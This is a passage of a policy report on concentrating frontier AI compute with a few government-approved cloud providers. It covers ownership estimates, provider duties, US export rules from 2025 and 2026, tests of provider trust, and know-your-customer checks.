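# Routing global AI compute through a few trusted cloud providers: safety benefits and concentration risks

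## Who owns AI compute, and what the proposal would change

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The most capable current models, known as frontier models, need a great deal of it, and five American companies own most of the world's supply. Some researchers and governments want to use this concentration of ownership to oversee AI. Under their proposal, large AI workloads would run only with trusted providers, which are data-centre companies that a government or an alliance has approved against stated criteria. These companies would check who their customers are, protect the models they host from theft, and refuse service to anyone who broke the rules. Critics reply that the scheme would give a few firms, and the governments that can command them, too much power over a technology that much else now depends on.

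### What the chips do, and how developers get them

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Training finds good values for the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this across an enormous body of text and other data. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the weights, unchanged, to turn a user's request into an answer. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip that does thousands of these calculations at once.

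Training and inference differ in how easily they can be supervised. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators that must constantly exchange results, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the technology of the time required those chips to be in one place. A training run of that size is hard to hide from the company that operates the data center. Inference is easier to split up because machines in different cities can serve different users.

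A developer can own its accelerators, as Google and Meta do, or rent them from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre companies, which in the US are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though Meta has no cloud division. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators, and the largest is CoreWeave. Many developers rent because a data centre requires a large investment before it earns any revenue, and because large operators run chips more cheaply.

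In practice these routes overlap. Microsoft takes capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Meta owns the equivalent of more than two million high-end Nvidia chips but also rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave. In 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor.

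### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave held roughly 4% of the world total and xAI roughly 3%, calculated from Epoch AI's figures. The rest belonged to dozens of smaller neoclouds, national projects outside the US, and companies such as Tesla.

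These shares are measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI divides another chip's peak speed by that number and multiplies the result by the quantity of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that peak speed is a rough measure, because memory and software also affect how useful a chip is. The conversion works better for training than for inference.

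No public register of accelerators exists, so the researchers estimate who owns them from sales. Nvidia told investors several times between 2024 and 2026 that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate that Microsoft contributed roughly 21% of that revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google about 8% each. Epoch AI then checks these shares against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025 because the older figure implied that Nvidia's portion of Meta's capital spending was shrinking in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI.

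A further correction accounts for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar. Epoch AI simply assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the company that designed them.

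Estimates made this way can change. When Epoch AI announced the data in a newsletter, it put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about 5%. An error of that size shifts the hyperscalers' share by about three percentage points. Both versions show a clear majority and a rise since early 2024, but the difference between 68% and 71% is too small to be reliable.

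The published ownership series stops at the end of 2025, so later changes are less certain, though sales figures give a partial view. Nvidia sold $48.7 billion of hardware to hyperscalers in its mid-2026 quarter (Chen, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, 2026), about half of the $96.2 billion total (International Business Times, *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom*, 2026). Since the five companies already owned around 60% of all Nvidia compute, a half share of new sales would slowly lower their overall share.

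Google's growing chip supply pushes the share in the opposite direction. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. However, some TPUs may now go to outside buyers, since Anthropic planned to purchase a large number in 2026. The share could have risen or fallen from 71%, but a collapse seems unlikely given these figures.

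The total stock of compute has changed far more than the shares. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported an Epoch AI count from July 2026 in which about 60 large sites, running or under construction, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. That implies a world total near 44 million, more than double everything sold by the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States.

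### Who uses them

The companies that own accelerators are not always the ones that use them. Google rents out much of what it owns, while cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The table gives estimates for late 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source |
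|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable because the company disclosed how much power its data centres draw. For DeepMind and Meta, the researchers had to guess how the parent company divides its fleet among frontier AI, cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

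The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of all AI compute depends on how long chips take to start running after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share was then 38% or 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion, "probably under half", is fair, though the slower assumption puts it in doubt. The rest served smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems, and work in areas such as biology and robotics.

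That division may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of running compute at the end of 2025, and both have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, even for capacity it leaves idle. This includes $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. By comparison, Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It also intends to set up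 its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), so it could come to own more of the compute it uses.

A compute provider is a natural checkpoint when it is a separate company from the developer, as Amazon is from Anthropic and Microsoft is from OpenAI. DeepMind, however, gets its compute from its own parent company. On the middle estimates, labs within companies that own their own chip fleets accounted for slightly over half of the compute that the five developers used. Under the proposal, those companies would be checking themselves unless an outside body did the checking.

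### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues give the fullest account of what such a checkpoint could do. They define compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for AI development and deployment. They deliberately include companies that supply only their own teams, so that a firm cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They give providers four roles.

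As a *securer*, the provider protects the building, network and machines so that outsiders cannot steal model weights or training methods, or shut down services that many people rely on. The developer is still responsible for some of the security, since a well-guarded data centre offers little protection if the developer's staff leak passwords.

As a *record keeper*, a cloud provider logs who used how much computing power and when. Providers already collect much of this information for billing. If the records are well organized, governments could use them to track AI development, and investigators could use them to trace a harmful system to the people who built it.

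In the more active *verifier* role, the provider would establish who the customer is, estimate how much compute a job has used, and infer the type of job, such as training a large model or serving one to users. Heim and colleagues judged this feasible with billing data and basic technical measurements. In 2024, providers could not determine finer details, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without inspecting the customer's code and data.

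Finally, as an *enforcer*, the provider would limit or withdraw access. It might refuse to host a model that lacks a required licence, or shut down a system that has started to spread like a computer worm.

Governments already use private companies in this way. Banks must identify their customers and stop suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank, so supervising them would be a smaller job. They treat reporting to government as a separate duty, because a provider can keep records and hand them over only when a law or warrant requires it. They also admit that the plan depends on several countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move their work to wherever oversight is weakest.

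These four roles do not require a small number of providers. A government could place the same duties on every company above a certain size. Restricting frontier work to a short approved list is a further step that needs a separate argument.

### The argument for a few trusted providers

Set out in full, the case has six premises:

1. Frontier AI needs large amounts of compute, so nobody can build the most capable models, or serve them to many users, on a small stock of chips.
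2. Governments can keep most of that compute with approved providers.
3. Those providers can identify their customers and see enough of what they do to notice a breach.
4. They protect model weights better than the alternatives would.
5. They can cut off customers who break the rules, and the customers cannot simply carry on elsewhere.
6. The resulting gains in safety outweigh the harm that concentration does.

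The premises depend on each other to different degrees. The fourth is almost independent of the rest, because if an approved data centre is harder to steal from, weights stored there are safer no matter how many chips others own. The fifth depends heavily on the second, because a customer who loses one supplier will look for another. The ownership figures support this part of the argument less than they seem to. The 29% of compute that the five hyperscalers did not own at the end of 2025 came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, over three times what OpenAI was using, although it was scattered among many owners. The third premise is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company.

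Under the sixth premise, the proposal should be compared with what would happen without it, a comparison both sides tend to skip. Most of the concentration already exists. The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years, in a market where scale lowers costs. Dropping the proposal would not bring that share back down, so critics can't fairly blame the proposal for the whole 71%.

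The design of new rules would determine how much they add to concentration. If only the five hyperscalers could qualify, every other owner would have to sell its chips, find other uses for them or give up frontier customers. If any company could qualify by passing a test, market shares might barely change, though the cost of passing would be a greater burden for a small neocloud than for Microsoft. Heim and colleagues expected their measures to have a limited effect on competition, since the duties would fall on providers with very large facilities and on customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That reasoning applies to a duty on every large provider but not to a closed list of approved providers, which they did not propose.

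Rules could also concentrate power even if chip ownership and market shares stayed the same. A company that now sells computing time under a commercial contract would gain the authority, and perhaps the legal duty, to decide who may develop advanced AI, and the state would back its refusals.

Supporters have to measure the benefits against the same baseline, crediting an approval rule only with the protection, checks and refusals it adds to existing arrangements. In 2025, Anthropic was already running its models in Amazon's and Google's data centres, under whatever physical security those companies had, and both companies kept billing records on it.

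## What makes a provider trusted

The argument for trusted providers depends on a government or an alliance approving companies by stated criteria, but it doesn't establish what those criteria should be. In practice, US officials have mostly considered where a company has its headquarters and, at times, how well it guards its buildings. They have given less weight to its past conduct, and almost none to whether it profits from the customers it is supposed to check.

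### Four tests of trust

A company's nationality is the country of its headquarters or of its ultimate parent company, though officials often examine its owners as well. States care about nationality because it gives them power over the company. Because Microsoft is American, the US government can demand records from it, fine it, or order it to drop a customer. This kind of legal ground is called a jurisdictional hook, and it justifies trust only for the state that holds it. The same facts give the Chinese government good reason to distrust Microsoft, and Microsoft can do little about that.

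A provider has more control over its security practices, which determine how hard it would be for a thief, a saboteur or a disloyal employee to reach the chips and the model weights. Security matters most directly to the developer whose weights the provider holds and to any government that fears a rival will steal them. Neither can inspect everything, so both usually rely on an auditor, and their trust in the provider then depends partly on their trust in the auditor.

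A record of compliance is evidence of what a company has done, and regulators may prefer it to promises. But a new company has no record, and a clean record may only mean that a company hasn't been caught yet. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). If the suspicion is right, anyone who judged Megaspeed by its record before the story broke could easily have approved it.

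A provider is independent to the extent that it has no stake in the results of its own checks. Google has very little independence when it checks Google DeepMind, and may not have much more when it checks Anthropic, which is both a customer for its compute and a competitor. Google has reason to overlook a breach to keep Anthropic's business, but also to report a false one to hurt a rival. Outsiders have the most to lose from biased checks, especially smaller developers that must compete with whichever company was treated leniently.

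### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Since 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has had a scheme for civilian trade in high technology that lets it approve a buyer once instead of approving every shipment. It calls the approved buyers "validated end users". In October 2024 the bureau opened the scheme to data centres, so that exporters could ship to them under one general authorisation after it had vetted their security. At that point the bureau had not publicly named any data centre that had passed, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

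Three months later the outgoing Biden administration published a much larger scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). By default, the rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in any foreign country, and to export the weights of the most capable closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The bureau reasoned that someone could steal or divert chips and weights once they were abroad, even if an approved company held them in an allied country with strong export controls. But it also believed that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that US developers might need large data centres overseas, so it relaxed the licensing requirements to varying degrees depending on the buyer and the destination.

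Countries fell into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies and partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier was Macau plus the countries in US Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Iran and North Korea. All other countries were in the middle tier. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the main controls as absolute caps on chips for each country, combined with limits on the share of its chips a company could place in each one. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence and were exempt from the caps, and the White House expected the great majority of orders to fall below that line (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

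Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, and the type of status they could seek depended on their nationality. According to *New BIS License Types C76*, a company from a Tier 1 country could seek universal status, a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. A company from a middle-tier country could seek only national status, which covered one named country, according to JD Supra. Its government also needed an arrangement with Washington. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status through no fault of its own.

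Universal status came with limits on geography. They appear in the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security attached to the rule, which measure a company's AI compute as the total processing performance of all the advanced chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries own:

- A universal validated end user could place no more than 25% of its AI compute outside Tier 1.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1.
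- If it had its headquarters in the US, it could place no more than 50% outside the US.

A company that wanted to use its whole 25% had to spread it over at least four countries, since three times 7% is only 21%. Unlike companies from allied countries such as Japan, American companies also had to keep some of their compute at home. This requirement probably had little effect on most of them, because so much of the world's compute is already in the United States.

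Under a percentage limit, a provider's room to expand in middle-tier countries would also have depended on how much compute it already owned. At the end of 2025, Google held an estimated 5 million H100-equivalents and CoreWeave about 800,000, so the 7% limit would have let Google put roughly 350,000 in one such country and CoreWeave about 56,000, even if their security had been identical. One argument for a percentage limit is that it stops a company of any size from moving most of its compute to a risky country.

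An approved data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standards for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or intrusion detectors with a response time of 15 minutes. Weights of the most advanced models had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. The provider also had to monitor and limit how fast data could leave through every interface that touched the weights. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could reach it only through a narrow, reviewed channel. Companies had until January 2026 to meet the conditions on buildings, software and staff vetting, eight months after they were due to comply with the rest of the rule.

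Some conditions concerned Chinese influence. A validated end user had to be free of ties to foreign military and intelligence bodies of concern, including joint research, and had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. It had to report investors from those places, except those with very small stakes in companies listed on Tier 1 exchanges. People who had worked for the Chinese government or military had to be escorted in its data centres, and people who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. Nationality therefore mattered for a provider's headquarters, owners, suppliers and employees' past jobs.

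The rule put less weight on a company's history. A provider needed "a credible plan to meet or demonstrated track record of meeting" the security standards, and similar wording covered human rights. This helped new entrants, who could qualify without a track record. To monitor providers afterwards, the bureau required a count of chips at each facility twice a year, five years of records, and cooperation with audits. It could revoke the status of a company that failed to comply.

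No condition required a provider to be independent of its customers. The limits on training applied to a provider's parents and subsidiaries, so an approved company needed permission to train a top model in a middle-tier country even if it called the work internal. But the provider carried out the monitoring and the checks on end users. The outside assessor examined the provider's security, and nobody outside the government was responsible for checking whether it had been lenient with its own laboratory.

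US regulators already require independent testing for some chip exports. In January 2026 they began to allow case-by-case licences for sending chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, on condition that a laboratory first tested each shipment. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that the laboratory may hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It must also have its headquarters in the United States. A comparable condition for cloud companies would disqualify Google from checking DeepMind. Nobody has proposed one, which is unsurprising in a market where a handful of companies both rent out computing power and use it themselves.

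### From non-enforcement to rescission

Companies were to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the decision to protests from US allies and from industry, including Oracle.

The text nevertheless stayed in the federal regulations for another year and a half. A copy on the site CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still contained the 50% limit on American companies. Some parts of the rule had restated older guidance, and according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether those parts still applied. The bureau settled one such question in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered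 Entities* (2026). It confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company is headquartered, even if the company operates elsewhere. An exporter selling to a subsidiary in Europe, for example, had to trace the subsidiary's ultimate owner. Legitimate data-centre operators did not have to switch off chips they already had.

The bureau formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights. The rule's scheme for approving compute providers was the most detailed that any government had written, but it left almost no evidence of how many companies could have met the conditions, what compliance would have cost a neocloud, or whether the half-yearly chip counts would have caught anyone.

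### The rule of November 2026

The document that ended the Diffusion Rule also contains its successor. The new rule addresses a gap that dates from 2009, when the bureau advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, advice it repeated in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The new rule only partly closes this gap. It attaches conditions to the chip, so whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the hardware.

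The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement covers exports, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. It can apply whichever foreign country the data centre is in, so Norway is covered as well as Malaysia. A Chinese customer renting computing power in Virginia appears to fall outside it, because a chip sold and used inside the United States is not exported, re-exported, or transferred abroad, and the bureau describes its target as overseas data centres.

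Access counts as significant above 12 million aggregate TPP (the combined processing performance of the chips involved), which is about 760 H100s. A provider cannot stay below this threshold by dividing the work among several buildings that it runs as one system. If a Chinese company rents 7 million TPP at each of two sites that share resources and balance their workloads, the rule treats the sites as linked data centres and the total is 14 million. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

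"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. Under the rule, chip exporters and data centres are expected to research their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. If a data centre receives its chips lawfully and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. The rule therefore covers compute providers as well as Nvidia and distributors.

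A licence may still be possible, since the bureau will review applications case by case. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products and posts to show users, because it considers them less of a security threat. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running.

A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue, or "face future export restrictions". A pending application would not be enough. Morrison Foerster also points to passages in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, and calls these passages significant but contestable.

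The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. Exporters still need a licence for the countries that required one before 2025, but the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement is gone. A Japanese cloud company can therefore receive chips in Japan without a licence again, as long as it is not renting large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

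Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are excluded from the five-country duty, on the condition that reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says that the American companies file these reports monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. The exclusion does not cover the duty on remote access. An American company can bring chips into its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company there.

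The rule took effect before the public could comment, under powers that Commerce found in a 2018 export-control law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments close on 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen that happen before. This matters to foreign data centres because the officials who set the test are not the ones with long experience of administering it.

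### Trust or nationality?

The stated conditions of the exclusion for American companies are a US headquarters or parent and the filing of reports, so it is a nationality test with a reporting duty added. An American start-up with careless staff and no track record can meet both conditions, while a Singaporean company with excellent security and a clean one needs a licence for the same chips in the same city.

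| Test | AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | US exclusion in the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Decided which status a company could seek | Decides who escapes the five-country licence |
| Security practice | Detailed standards with a yearly outside audit | Not among the stated conditions |
| Record of compliance | A track record or a credible plan | No past record needed; monthly reports from now on |
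| Independence from customers | No condition | No condition |

There is a reasonable defence of this approach. The five-country licence is meant to stop diversion, in which chips arrive legally in one country but end up with someone else. In 2025 the bureau cited published reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. An American parent company would risk a great deal by joining such a scheme, because US prosecutors can reach its executives and bank accounts. Checking where a company is headquartered is also faster than a full security audit, which takes months. Monthly reports would give the government a better view of where chips are than the Diffusion Rule's half-yearly counts.

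Still, legal jurisdiction over a provider is mostly useful after something has gone wrong. The power to prosecute an American company may deter it from reselling chips, but it does not stop a burglar or a hacker from getting in. Nationality is a fair shortcut if the purpose is only to prevent resale, but a poor one for choosing who should hold the weights of a frontier model. The exclusion should not be taken as evidence that American companies have passed a test for holding those weights.

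### Vetting by a supplier

Nvidia, as well as governments, influences which providers get chips. It has reportedly demanded that foreign cloud companies limit the revenue they earn from Chinese customers. A company that depends on Nvidia's hardware has a strong reason to agree, since Nvidia can sell its next chips to other companies. Nvidia can make this demand without a new law or a public hearing, and a cloud company that thinks Nvidia has treated it unfairly has no licensing office to appeal to.

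Revenue is also an odd measure because it doesn't track how much AI compute a company rents out. A Chinese retailer that rents ordinary web servers adds to a cloud company's Chinese revenue without using any AI accelerators. A very large cloud company could earn a small part of its income from China and still rent out far more than 12 million TPP. The condition may have some value as a warning sign, since a new company that gets nearly all of its money from Chinese customers deserves a closer look, but it doesn't measure the company's security.

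The larger problem is that Nvidia profits from the sales it vets. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The allegations remain unproven, but they illustrate why a supplier's approval is weak evidence on its own, because turning away a buyer that large would have been expensive. Nvidia does have a motive to be careful, since a scandal can bring tighter export rules, as the events of November 2026 suggest. That motive is strongest when the risk of exposure is high, and it depends on governments to keep that risk high.

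### Three hard cases

An American company counts as trustworthy for the purpose of the US government's five-country licence even if its security is weak, and it can fill a data centre in Thailand as long as the required reports are filed. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could not have become a universal validated end user until it improved its security. But both rules are export controls, and neither sets security standards for chips that an American company buys and runs at home, where most of its compute is likely to be. A developer that wants to keep its model weights safe would be right to go elsewhere. The company is trusted in the sense that a government has cleared it to hold chips, but it cannot be trusted with the role of securer that Heim and colleagues describe.

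An allied company with strong security has nearly the opposite problem. Under the 2025 Diffusion Rule, a Japanese cloud company that wanted to build a large data centre in Malaysia could have earned universal status and then placed up to 7% of its compute there. Under the November 2026 rule, it needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. Strong security might help its application but does not exempt it. On this point the Diffusion Rule was closer to a real test of trust, because the company could do something to pass it. The 2026 rule is less restrictive for the same company in Japan, where the worldwide licence requirement no longer applies.

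The last case is a Chinese hyperscaler that Beijing trusts. It might have excellent guards, a long record of obeying Chinese regulators and a strict policy of refusing suspicious customers. No security audit would make it a trusted provider under US rules, since the Diffusion Rule barred companies from D:5 countries, including China, from both kinds of approved status. Under the June 2026 guidance, the licence requirement applies to such a company wherever it operates. The rules can even be stricter outside China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China, but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that wanted them in other countries.

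For Beijing, the same company is the obvious choice for all four jobs of a compute provider, and Amazon is the security risk. So the phrase "a few trusted providers" is incomplete without naming the government that trusts them, and a worldwide scheme would need either two lists or an agreement to recognise each other's. Security is the most promising basis for such an agreement, because engineers in both countries could measure a guard's response time or test a network in the same way. The two countries would find it harder to agree on whom to keep out. The Diffusion Rule's staff vetting singled out people who had worked for the Chinese state, and a Chinese version would presumably do the same for people who had worked for the American state.

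## Checking who the customer is

A government-approved provider still has to find out who its customers are. Banks have had this duty for decades, and most proposals for compute use their procedure, the know-your-customer (KYC) check.

### What a check consists of

Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 10,000 accelerators. The provider first checks the company's legal name, registration, address and directors against government registers. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites the US Treasury definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The control test matters because five investors with 20% each all fall below the ownership threshold, even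 if one of them controls the company.

Next the provider asks what the customer wants the chips for. It also compares the names it has collected with sanctions lists and with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. After the contract starts, the provider has to ask again if the customer changes owners or suddenly orders three times as many chips. If the answers look wrong, it reports its suspicion to the authorities.

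A KYC check relies on documents, contracts and bills, and doesn't involve reading the customer's code or data. It can establish that a customer is a biotechnology company in Osaka owned by its two founders, but not whether they are designing a vaccine or a pathogen. Continued monitoring comes closest to answering that question, because a provider needs some idea of what a customer is running to notice that it doesn't match the stated purpose.

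### Egan and Heim's proposal

When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies could rent out advanced chips without verifying who the customer was. They proposed requiring customer checks from every US provider with enough of the right chips to train a frontier model, which in practice meant companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Full checks would apply only to customers whose use crossed a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. Since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, Egan and Heim reasoned that any customer above the threshold could afford to comply.

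A provider can calculate the total operations a customer has used from its billing records by multiplying the hours each chip ran by the chip's speed. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be close to outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. Ten thousand H100s at their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so they would reach that threshold in just under 12 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80%, which here would come on the sixth and tenth days. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Real jobs run well below peak speed, so this method would tend to trigger warnings too early.

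Egan and Heim expected providers to know much sooner in practice. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team, and most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

The proposal called for regular reviews of the threshold. It projected that the compute used for training would keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, training compute grows 8 to 64 times in three years, so a threshold still set at GPT-4's level would by now catch many developers who are nowhere near the frontier. But a threshold that rises in step with the largest models could miss developers who use better training methods to reach the same capability with less compute. The proposal also doesn't cover inference, so a customer who rented chips only to run a stolen model might never face the full check.

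Egan and Heim's main argument for checking access is that a chip seller can't take the chip back or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer who acquires a few chips at a time can eventually assemble a large cluster. A provider that rents out computing power can stop supplying it. The provider can also see how much each customer uses, allow small jobs, stop large ones, and tighten the limit if relations with a country deteriorate. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would cost American companies business and push China to build its own supply.

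Ending a customer's rental prevents future use of the provider's chips, but it doesn't undo training. Once training is finished, the customer can copy the model's weights to its own machines. Renting's advantage over selling chips therefore depends on identifying a customer who shouldn't have access before the training run ends. In the example above, the provider has less than two weeks to do this.

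### Two orders and an unfinished rule

On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The order targeted hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a further rule requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

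*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that January, combined the two orders. It covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power and storage. They would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a model of the kind Biden's order described. The Commerce Secretary could also have told providers to restrict accounts from a particular country, or from a person with a pattern of misuse. A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it already followed good practice against abuse.

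Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on a few very large customers of any nationality, but the proposed rule required basic checks on a huge number of foreign customers and exempted American ones. They had suggested combining the two approaches, with a light check for every customer and a full check for those above the threshold.

The consultation also suggests that providers knew little about their customers. In 2021, companies told the department that they collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, and others warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign cloud providers. SIIA, a software trade association, objected that the 2024 proposal would raise costs and create privacy problems, particularly for small and medium-sized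 businesses.

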